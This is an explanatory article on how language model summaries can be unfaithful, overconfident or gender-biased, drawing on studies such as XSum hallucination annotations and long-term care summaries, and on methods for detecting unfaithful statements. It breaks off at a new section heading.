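# Why fluent language model answers can be unfaithful, overconfident or biased

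## What can be wrong with an answer that reads well?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and draft official records. Their output is nearly always fluent, meaning that it reads as natural, well-formed language, whether or not its content is right.

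A fluent answer can misreport the document it summarises, express more certainty than the model's track record justifies, or describe a woman differently from a man in exactly the same position. Researchers call these failures unfaithfulness, overconfidence and social bias. All three can appear in the same fluent paragraph, and readers can easily confuse them, but each has its own definition and needs its own test.

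### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Their example is the string "so long and thanks for". The model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a word at random in line with these probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again on the longer string. Once "all" is in place, "the" comes out at 0.77. The loop continues until the model generates a special marker that ends the response. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "words" will do.)

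Multiplying the probabilities at each step gives the probability of a longer stretch of text. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The calculation does not depend on whether the resulting sentence is true.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers give the model an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and have it predict each word from the words before. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the actual next word more probable. These adjustments reduce the total penalty over the text, where the penalty for each word is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is about 0.8 for a word predicted at 0.44 and about 2.5 for a word predicted at 0.08.

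A language model can learn a great deal by predicting the next word. Jurafsky and Martin list some sentences whose last word a model could learn to supply: the square root of 4 is "2", the author of *A Room of One's Own* is "Virginia Woolf", and "The professor said that" continues with "he". The last example reflects a pattern in the text rather than a fact about professors, but the training procedure cannot treat it differently from the other two.

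A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is a different thing from answering. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages:

- In instruction tuning, the model learns from many examples of instructions paired with suitable responses.
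- In preference alignment, people or another model compare two candidate answers, and training makes the preferred one more probable and the other less so.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model earns a reward for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

Some developers also write down the behaviour they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) plays a central part in training Anthropic's Claude models, but it acknowledges that their behaviour may not always match what it describes.

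Training methods differ in how far they reward supported or true statements. Pretraining rewards probable text. So does the older practice of training a summariser to reproduce human-written summaries word by word. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) points out that this practice "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". Preference alignment rewards whichever answer the judge liked better. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, two answers address whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer falsely states that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies, and it was preferred because the alternative was just "yes". Verifiable rewards come closest to rewarding truth, but only where a checkable answer exists, and some versions check only the form of a response,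 such as its length or keywords.

Cleaner training text would help, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model pretrained on an error-free corpus would still make errors. Their contrast between spelling and birthdays helps explain why fluency comes much more easily than accuracy. A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur throughout the corpus, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday it has not seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues also warn against blaming word-by-word prediction itself, since people produce one word at a time too.

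### An invented patient

Here is a made-up case. A social worker writes this note:

> Mr Hale is 81 and lives alone in a ground-floor flat. He fell twice in March. He cannot bathe or climb stairs without help. His daughter visits on Sundays.

A model turns it into two sentences:

> Mr Hale, 81, lives alone and has fallen twice since his hip operation. He is unable to bathe or climb stairs without help.

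This reads like a competent care record, but the note does not mention a hip operation. A language model generates text from probabilities, and one trained on many records of older people who fall could easily assign a high probability to "hip operation" at that point.

Below the summary, the model prints 95% as its confidence that the summary contains no errors. Suppose the care service has checked several hundred earlier summaries with the same figure and found no errors in 70% of them.

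Now someone changes "Mr" to "Mrs", "he" to "she" and "his" to "her", leaves everything else alone and runs the model again:

> Mrs Hale, 81, lives alone and has fallen twice since her hip operation. Despite her limitations, she manages at home with some help.

A manager with one free carer and these two summaries would probably send the carer to Mr Hale. Neither summary looks unfair unless it is compared with the other. Even a clear difference between the two is weak evidence of bias, because the program picks its words partly at random and two runs on the same note can differ. To show bias, the care service would need many pairs in which the difference is mostly in the same direction.

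### What each failure compares

A text is **faithful** to its source if everything in it is stated in the source, in the same or different words, or can fairly be inferred from it. Both summaries are unfaithful because of the hip operation.

**Factuality** is how well a text matches the world. If Mr Hale did have a hip operation and the social worker left it out, the summary would be factual on that point but still unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept added background if it was true and improved the summary, though they noted that the field had reached no consensus. Such additions may well improve a sports report, but they are harder to defend in a care record, because a reader who has only the summary cannot tell which additions are true.

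The popular word for all this, "hallucination", covers both comparisons. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how its meaning has changed. Machine translation researchers first used it for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to passages that the input document did not support, and many later papers use it for any fluent false statement. In the paper's test case, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

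Researchers still define "hallucination" in different ways. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, treats "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination" as two types of hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard test for models), separates hallucination from factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates them, because judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, whereas judging hallucination requires only the evidence that the model should have used. In most cases, a workable rule is to call content a hallucination if the source does not support it or, when there is no source, if it is false.

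"Faithfulness" can also mean how accurately an explanation of a model's decision reflects the process that produced that decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both use the word this way. Everything below concerns faithfulness to a source instead.

**Calibration** compares confidence with accuracy. Confidence is the probability a model gives that its answer is right, and researchers read it either from the model's internal probabilities or from the words and figures in its answer. It differs from the next-word probabilities described above: the 0.44 for "all" measures how likely the word is to come next, which tells nobody whether a claim is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the idea with 100 predictions, each at a confidence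 of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. In symbols, for every value *p* between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

The invented model's 95% confidence is 25 percentage points above its 70% accuracy, so it is overconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Mr Hale's summary either contains an error or doesn't, so checking it alone couldn't show whether 95% was a fair figure to print.

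**Social bias** is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people by gender, race or another group trait, where the task does not justify the difference. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran the Mr-and-Mrs test on real care records. Rickman first removed any that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific parts of the body, for example in noting a past mastectomy, because swapping the pronouns in those would have described a different situation, which could justify a different output. For the rest, Rickman used counterfactual fairness, which counts a model as fair to a person if its output would have been the same had only that person's gender been different.

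### Any one failure can occur without the others

The care service could fix one of these faults and still leave others in place. If it made the model print 70% instead of 95%, the figure would match the record, but the summaries would still mention the hip operation. If it deleted the hip operation from both summaries, they would be faithful, but Mrs Hale would still sound less in need than Mr Hale. If it gave Mrs Hale the same wording as Mr Hale, the two would be treated equally, but both summaries would still include the unsupported operation.

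An answer can be faithful to its source but false, or true but unfaithful. If Mr Hale is really 87 and the social worker mistyped his age as 81, a summary that gives his age as 81 is faithful but false. Even a perfectly faithful summariser is therefore only as reliable as its source documents. The Sherlock Holmes answer, on the other hand, is true but contradicts its source.

Calibration does not make a model accurate. A model that is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated at that level, but it is still wrong on 40% of them. Kalai and colleagues note that a model which gave every possible string the same probability would score perfectly on their measure of calibration without any knowledge of the language. A model that was always right but always reported 70% confidence would be badly calibrated because it was underconfident. Calibration is useful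 because a reader who sees 60% confidence knows to check the answer.

A model can report its source faithfully, state its confidence accurately and still treat groups differently, because faithfulness applies only to what a text includes. A summary can leave out a diagnosis, or replace a precise term with a vague one, without adding anything unsupported by the source.

Rickman found that a model can summarise the same record differently for a man and a woman. He took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a male and a female version of each, and had four models summarise both. Gemma, a small Google model released in 2024, used the word "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's had "subsequent health complications",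 which is vague but entirely faithful to the record.

Rickman then checked whether the models had invented diagnoses for one sex by searching all the summaries for 54 medical terms. The search found 18 cases in which a term had no basis in the original record, out of about 1.6 million opportunities. That is too few to explain the gap, which Rickman attributes mainly to the omission of specific problems from the texts about women. The search covered only diagnoses, so it may have missed other unsupported details, and the study did not measure calibration. Still, it is good evidence that a check for invented content can find almost nothing wrong with a biased model. The bias was also not inevitable, since Llama 3, a Meta model of similar size and date, showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or word counts on the same records.

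Researchers documented these failures separately over about five years. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found gender stereotypes in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from which words appear near each other in text. Guo and colleagues (2017) reported that modern neural networks were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but no longer well calibrated. Maynez and colleagues (2020) asked trained readers to compare machine-written summaries with the original news articles, and the readers found substantial unsupported content in every system's output. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that ever larger models absorb the biases of their training text, and that people read meaning and intent into fluent output that has neither.

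## How often did summarisers add things their source did not say?

Extractive programs summarise a text by copying its most important sentences, and abstractive programs write new ones. Copied sentences are rarely wrong, but they can read badly side by side because they come from different parts of the text. By 2017 neural networks could write new sentences fluently, and most researchers judged the summaries by how much of the important content they captured.

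In *Faithful to the Original* (2017), Cao, Wei and colleagues compared 100 machine-written headlines with their sources by hand. A standard network of the time had written each headline from the opening sentence of a news story. They classed 68 headlines as faithful and 27 as "fake"; the other five were too incomplete to judge. One source sentence reported that the UN refugee agency had pulled out of a joint scheme to return refugees to Bosnia, which delayed the return of a group of Bosnian Muslims. The network's headline was "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia". Every word comes from the source sentence, but the headline wrongly says that the people were postponed and that the agency left the country. Cao and colleagues noticed that the network tended to treat the words closest to a verb as its subject or object. When they also gave it short factual statements extracted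 from the sentence, such as "repatriation was postponed friday", the number of fake headlines fell from 27 to 6.

A hundred headlines is a small sample, and each headline summarised only one sentence. In 2020 Maynez and colleagues checked a much larger sample of summaries, written from whole news articles.

### How the 2020 study worked

The team used XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote it. The summary is the article's own opening sentence, which the makers of XSum cut off and stored separately. Summarisers learned from 204,045 of the pairs. From the 11,334 that XSum reserves for testing, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random and collected summaries from four systems:

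- PtGen, a recurrent network that can copy words straight from the article
- TConvS2S, a convolutional network that also uses information about the article's topics
- TranS2S, a Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that learned only from XSum
- BertS2S, a similar Transformer that started from BERT, a model with pretraining on general text

They added the journalists' own sentences, which made 2,500 pairs of article and summary. Three trained annotators read each pair, marked any words that the article did not support, and labelled each marked passage as an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the source, while extrinsic ones add material that a reader could not infer from it, like Mr Hale's hip operation. Paraphrases and fair inferences counted as neither, and the annotators had strict instructions to ignore the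 summary's quality.

In a second round, three annotators judged whether the summaries with unsupported content were nevertheless true. They could use the article, Wikipedia and Google Search, and a summary passed only if they found evidence for everything in it. The team presumed the journalists' sentences were true and left them out of this round.

### The London mayoral example

Maynez and colleagues illustrate the errors with the BBC News article *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate*. The reference summary was the article's opening sentence, which said that Goldsmith "will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives" and ended with "it has been announced". The systems received only the rest of the article.

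PtGen produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", followed by "to elect a new Conservative MP". Goldsmith's first name was Zac, he belonged to a different party, and he had won a nomination, not an election. "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article, so it is an extrinsic hallucination. (UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, which may explain where the name came from.)

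TranS2S made an intrinsic error when it called Sadiq Khan, the Labour candidate, "Former London mayor". Khan, London and the office of mayor are all in the article, but nothing there supports combining them this way.

Researchers have since defined the two types differently. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, a benchmark for summaries by newer models, reserve "intrinsic" for content that the passage contradicts. The Khan error is harder to classify under that definition, because nothing in the article rules out that he had once been mayor. *HalluLens* uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with a model's training data. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses the older sense, separating contradictions of the source from unsupported additions. So "extrinsic" error rates from different studies may not be comparable.

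PtGen's summary scored quite well on ROUGE, the usual automatic measure of summary quality. ROUGE counts the overlap between a summary and a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × (shared words) ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference).

PtGen's sentence has 19 words and the reference has 16. They share eight, if different endings of the same word count as a match: "Goldsmith", "has", "been", "the", "London", "Conservative", "mayor" (for "mayoral") and "elected" (for "election"). The score is 2 × 8 ÷ 35, or 45.7%. The Khan summary scored lower, at 35.3%. So did the summary from a fifth system, based on an early GPT model, at 42.4%. In that summary, "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" was seeking to become Labour's candidate. BertS2S, which got the story right, scored 66.7%.

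ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, did rank PtGen's summary last, because it shares only one pair with the reference, "has been". But over the whole sample, neither version of ROUGE correlated closely with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness.

### What the annotators found

The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each source. A summary can contain both types of hallucination.

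| Summaries from | Any hallucination | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | 73.1 | 64.1 | 16.9 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| PtGen | 75.3 | 63.3 | 19.9 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 78.5 | 71.5 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 79.3 | 68.1 | 19.1 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| Journalists | 76.9 | 73.1 | 7.4 | 23.1 | not checked |

Between 73.1% and 79.3% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination. These figures are conservative, because a summary counted only if all three annotators had marked the same word. The second round included 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries (93%), apparently because a summary needed a mark from only one annotator to be included.

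The journalists' rate, 76.9%, is similarly high because of the way XSum was put together. A journalist who gives a full name or a date in the opening sentence has no reason to repeat it further down, so once XSum removes that sentence to use as the summary, the rest of the article no longer supports the detail. Even some of the journalists' intrinsic "errors" were harmless. In one example from Maynez and colleagues, the article mentions both Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them, and the journalist writes "President Obama".

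The total rate therefore cannot separate careful writers from careless ones. The intrinsic rate is more useful, because the systems misrepresented material from the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. Checking whether the summaries were true is also more useful, as only 34.7% of those from BertS2S, the best system, were faithful or at least true.

Maynez and colleagues reported that over 90% of BertS2S's hallucinations were false, but their full results give a slightly lower figure. Of all its summaries, 73.1% contained a hallucination and 7.8% contained one but were still true, so about 89% of the hallucinated summaries were false or unconfirmed. Across all four systems, the figure was 93%.

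These percentages count whole summaries, so one false detail outweighs any number of true additions. The "Zac Goldwin" summary correctly dated the election to 2016, which the article did not, but it would still fail. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, instead counted individual names, places, dates and numbers. They checked 2,838 of these in 800 XSum summaries by BART, a newer pretrained model. Leaving aside 55 intrinsic errors, the articles did not support 862 of them, of which 441 were true and 421 were not. That is far better than one in ten, but it gives a reader only about an even chance that a given addition is true. The better model probably explains some of the improvement, but much of it must come from counting details instead of whole summaries.

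### Why the systems added unsupported details

The training data partly explains these additions. When a reference summary contains facts that its article lacks, researchers call this divergence between source and reference. A system trained on 204,045 such pairs learns to supply a first name, a job title or a year, whether or not the article contains it.

Training strengthens this habit because, as in pretraining, it penalises the system for giving low probabilities to the words in the text it must predict, which here is the reference summary. Suppose the reference contains "2016" but the article has no date. A system that gives "2016" a probability of 0.05 incurs a penalty of about 3.0 for that word, while one that gives it 0.5 incurs only about 0.7. Training thus favours a high probability for the reference's wording, whether or not the article supports it.

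Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) came close to testing the effect of divergence directly in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They trained two BART models on the same news reports and editors' summaries, but cut the reports to 800 words for one model and 500 for the other. They left the summaries whole, so the 500-word model learned from summaries that contained more facts missing from its input. Annotators found 73.5% of the 800-word model's output consistent with the reports, against 66.5% for the 500-word model. The 500-word model also reworded more, which accounts for some of the gap, but its output was still less consistent at the same level of rewording (64.4% against 68.9%).

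Summarisers trained on the same pairs of articles and summaries differed in how often they were faithful, so bad data cannot be the only cause. These summarisers have an encoder, which turns the article into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the summary from those numbers. If the decoder makes too little use of the article, it writes whatever words usually come next. Maynez and colleagues think that pretraining made BertS2S less prone to this. Its summaries were faithful 26.9% of the time, against 20.7% for TranS2S, which had no pretraining.

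PtGen's ability to copy words helped it avoid extrinsic hallucination, for which it had the lowest rate, but it had the highest rate of intrinsic hallucination. It could take the right words from the source and connect them wrongly, like the network that described the Bosnian Muslims as postponed.

### Rewording and faithfulness

Longer stretches of copying do protect against errors, and in 2021 two teams measured how much.

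Dreyer and colleagues made the same trained model copy more or less while it was writing. Their program multiplied the probability of a summary by a discount for every passage copied from the article. For a passage of *n* words the discount is

2^(−*n*²/*h*²),

where *h* sets how strict the program is. With *h* = 4, copying four words in a row halves the probability and copying eight in a row divides it by 16, so the model looks for other wording. To get more copying, the team turned the discount into a bonus.

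They scored each batch of summaries from 0 to 100 for rewording and had annotators judge whether a sentence from each summary was consistent with the article. (They call this factuality, but here it is called faithfulness.) For a model trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the share judged consistent fell from 94.8% at a rewording score of 9.7 to 76.7% at a score of 70.8. For a model trained on XSum, it fell from 53.7% at a score of 55.8 to 40.7% at a score of 88.3. In one example, the article was about a panda cub that made its debut in a five-minute live stream. Two summaries that stayed close to the original wording were correct, but the most heavily reworded one incorrectly described the cub as born that day, in a birth that lasted five minutes.

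In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) varied the training data instead. They sorted examples by the share of the summary's words that came from the article, split them into quarters and trained a separate BART model on each. On news headlines, annotators rated summaries from the model trained on the most reworded quarter faithful 71.8% of the time, compared with 89.2% for the model trained on the most copied quarter. On instructions from wikiHow, the figures were 67.8% and 91.1%.

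This makes some claims of progress hard to interpret. Loss truncation, an earlier method, drops the training examples that the model predicts least well, on the theory that many of them contain unsupported facts. In the headline test it raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%. But it also made the model copy more, and Ladhak and colleagues found that an ordinary model with that much copying would have been at least as faithful. If a developer reports better faithfulness but not the amount of copying, the improvement may come only from more copying.

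The trade-off between rewording and faithfulness is not fixed. At the same halfway level of rewording, Dreyer and colleagues estimated 84.4% consistency for the CNN and *Daily Mail* model but only 56.7% for the XSum model, so a model's training data matters as well as how much it rewords. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgements to pick the best of four candidate headlines for each article, the chosen headlines were 98% faithful and copied less than the ordinary model's. A good reworded headline was nearly always among the four, but it was hard to recognise. Headlines picked by a trained checker also copied less than the ordinary model's, but they were only slightly more faithful, at 84.2%.

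Research on large language models has found the same tension between rewording and faithfulness. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that these models reword scientific abstracts less than human researchers do. *BLooP* (2026) presents a method that deliberately gives up some rewording for faithfulness, with no loss of readability in a human evaluation. According to Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, strategies that have a model reason explicitly first often bring its summaries closer to the reference summaries but may make them less faithful.

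### Are true additions acceptable?

Maynez and colleagues defend true additions because people who summarise in their own words naturally draw on what they already know. Cao, Dong and Cheung make the same case with an article that refers only to "Mr Juncker". BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which was correct and probably helped readers who did not follow EU politics. It seems perverse to treat that as the same kind of error as "Nigel Goldsmith". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepts that such additions could improve summaries, but notes that few researchers had evaluated them.

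Cao and colleagues (2017) took the strict view that a summary must agree with the facts in its source. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned a similar standard into an evaluation procedure in which annotators judge whether an identified source supports what the model wrote.

As with the care record, a reader who has only the summary cannot tell true additions from false ones, which is the practical argument for the strict view. True additions can also go out of date. Juncker left the Commission in 2019, but a model trained on older news could still give him the same title in a summary of a later article.

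As a compromise, Bao and colleagues gave annotators two extra labels: "benign", for unsupported content that a reader would accept or welcome, and "questionable", for cases where people might disagree about whether the content was unsupported. Most of the annotators were experts in detecting hallucinations, but they found the new labels hard to apply consistently. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for telling clean summaries from clearly bad ones and 0.58 when the borderline labels were included.

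The models' ranking also depended on which hallucinations were counted. On a set of deliberately difficult summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when benign and questionable ones were included.

The strict rule is the safer default for a summary that someone will act on without opening the original. It can still allow useful background. A summariser can give Juncker's title and cite a second document that supports it, so that the reader can check the addition.

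## Can software detect unfaithful statements?

Checking a summary by hand is slow because the checker also has to read the source. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) needed about four minutes to review each statement, though many of the statements were hard cases. A care service that produces thousands of summaries could not spend that long on every sentence. Researchers have tried to automate the checking with entailment tests, question answering, specially trained detectors and general-purpose language models used as judges.

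### Entailment and question answering

A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Entailment runs in one direction. For example, the social worker's note entails that Mr Hale is over 80, but that statement does not entail the note. Maynez and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction, writing in one place that a summary should entail its document and in another that the document should entail the summary. The useful test for faithfulness is whether the source entails the summary.

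Entailment programs learn from large collections of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. Given a new pair, the program outputs a probability for each label. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, noted that this training suits single sentences, but a source is usually a whole document. In their example, a program compared a four-sentence document with a three-sentence summary and gave a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. They then compared each summary sentence with every source sentence and kept its highest entailment score. The first two summary sentences scored 0.98 and 0.99, and the unsupported one scored 0.04.

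A less direct method uses question answering. In *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), one program picks out a name or noun phrase in the summary and writes a question that the phrase answers. Another program answers the question from the source alone. If the two answers share few words, or the source has no answer, the summary is probably unfaithful. For example, one summary of a football report said Dean Marney and Steven Reid might return. When asked who might return with Reid, the program reading the source answered "Ross Wallace" instead of Marney.

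Both methods make mistakes, as another invented summary of Mr Hale's note shows. The note gives his age and his falls in separate sentences, and it records that his daughter visits "on Sundays".

> Mr Hale, 81, fell twice in March. He has needed help to bathe since his hip operation. His daughter visits weekly.

Only the hip operation is unsupported. The table shows how simple versions of the two tests could handle each sentence.

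| Summary sentence | Sentence-by-sentence entailment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Hale, 81, fell twice in March. | Low score, because no single source sentence gives both his age and the falls | "How many times did Mr Hale fall in March?" Both answers are "twice". |
| He has needed help to bathe since his hip operation. | Low score, because no source sentence mentions an operation | "What has Mr Hale needed to bathe since his hip operation?" Both answers are "help". |
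| His daughter visits weekly. | High score, because visiting on Sundays implies visiting weekly | "How often does his daughter visit?" The answers are "weekly" and "on Sundays". |

The entailment test catches the hip operation but also rejects the accurate first sentence. The question-answering test rejects the accurate last sentence because "weekly" and "on Sundays" have no words in common, and it misses the operation because its question is worded as if the operation were a fact. A better question, such as "Since when has he needed help to bathe?", would catch the error if the answering program recognised that the note doesn't answer it. Recognising missing answers is a weak point for these programs. When Durmus and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand, the answering program behaved correctly on 78%, and most of its errors came from misjudging whether the source contained an answer.

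### Which test agrees with people?

Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic measures with their annotators' judgements of the 2020 summaries. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if a measure ranks the summaries exactly as the annotators do and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. One measure, BERTScore, resembles ROUGE but compares words by meaning in context instead of requiring exact matches.

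| Measure | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Entailment had clearly the highest correlation, though at 0.431 it was only moderate. Question answering was almost useless. Maynez and colleagues suspected that errors had accumulated, because the question-writing program had learned from human prose but had to work from flawed machine summaries. One summary said that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer "coal" was also in the article, so the question did not expose the faulty summary.

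Durmus and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. On XSum summaries, their question-answering method had a correlation of 0.21 with human judgements, while entailment had a correlation of −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. They used an older entailment program, which tended to classify unfaithful sentences as faithful when they shared many words with the source.

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) attributed such contradictions to differences in the programs and data that each team used. They rebuilt the question-answering method piece by piece and found that the most important steps were writing the questions and recognising those that the source could not answer. With better programs for these steps, question answering beat the best entailment test on a shared benchmark, and combining the two methods did better still. The 0.044 therefore reflects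 one set of programs from 2020 and is weak evidence about the method itself.

The accuracy of entailment checks also depends heavily on the program used. Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50%. With a program trained on one standard dataset, splitting the texts into sentences raised the score of their simpler method from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a program that had also learned from closely matched examples, the same method scored 72.1% whether or not they split the texts, so the better training data had made splitting unnecessary.

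### Choosing the most faithful summary

A measure that needs no human-written reference can also help a system choose its output. For each article, Maynez and colleagues picked whichever of their four systems' summaries the entailment program scored highest. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S, the best single system. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.42 to 35.93, partly because the other three systems wrote summaries that were less like the references. When the team trained the entailment program further on their annotators' labels, the faithful share was 31.7% and ROUGE-1 rose back to 37.31.

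That is a real gain, but more than two-thirds of the chosen summaries were still unfaithful, and selection cannot help when all the candidates are unfaithful.

A program can also get a nearly perfect entailment score by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always entails, even if that sentence is a useless summary. A summariser trained to maximise entailment alone would probably learn to copy in this way. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend pairing entailment with a reference-based measure such as ROUGE.

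### Detectors trained for the job

Newer detectors learn directly from documents paired with supported and unsupported statements. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a large language model write some of the training data.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion adjustable numbers, to give a verdict and explain it. They started from public examples that already had labels and had a larger model write an explanation and a verdict for each. They then discarded an example if:

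- the larger model's verdict disagreed with the label
- the explanation did not make the small model more confident in the correct label
- the example did not help the small model with at least half of a varied set of test cases.

Filtering cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. The small model learned from these and then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct verdicts, proper formatting and useful explanations. An explanation counted as useful if another model, with no special training in detection, reached the correct verdict after reading it.

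On 12 sets of test examples, FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4, against 86.1 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported statements, so a detector cannot do well by approving everything. Without the filtering, FaithLens scored only 81.2. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is negligible and varies by task. FaithLens scored higher on XSum summaries (79.0 to 72.7) but lower on summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles (84.9 to 87.9). Its cost advantage is much more impressive. Checking about 1,200 examples cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2, so a service could practically use FaithLens to check every summary it produces. FaithLens gives only a verdict of "faithful" or "hallucinated", so it cannot separate harmless background from a dangerous invention.

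### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can do the same job without special training. A developer gives it the source and the summary and asks whether the source supports everything in the summary. But a model used as a judge has some of the same weaknesses as a human reader. According to Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, such judges are "often fooled by the fluency of the text" and miss many errors.

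Judges can also favour their own writing, so *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) excludes each model's scores for its own summaries. With those scores excluded, all five judges rated human summaries as more faithful than the models'.

Simple methods sometimes detect unfaithful statements better than complex ones. Schmidtová, Dusek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested several methods on short hotel descriptions and found that word overlap had a correlation of 0.63 with human judgements, often better than more complex methods. Word overlap did far worse on the news summaries in XSum. Hotel descriptions probably leave less room for rewording, so a missing word is more likely to mean a missing fact. It therefore makes sense to test a detector on the kind of text it will check before relying on it.

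FaithBench tests detectors on difficult material. It has 75 articles, each with summaries by ten models, and Bao and colleagues chose articles whose summaries existing detectors had often disagreed about. Annotators marked unsupported or contradictory content as "unwanted" unless one of the two borderline labels, "benign" and "questionable", applied. Most detectors were right only about 50% of the time. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, that figure does not apply to ordinary summaries, and it is particularly unfair to the detectors used to choose them.

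Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, retested a range of detectors on FaithBench, leaving out the benign and questionable cases. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. They then tried a method called FaithJudge, which gives the judge the other nine summaries of the same article as worked examples, with the passages that annotators marked, the labels they chose and the relevant parts of the source. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84.0%. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones.

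Annotated summaries help the judge only with other summaries of the same article. If annotators have already found that three models gave the wrong date for an event, the judge can check the next summary for that date. FaithJudge therefore works well as a fixed test for new models, but it cannot check a summary of Mr Hale's note unless someone has already annotated other summaries of the same note. Even with the annotations, it misses nearly one in five unfaithful summaries.

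### How reliable are the human labels?

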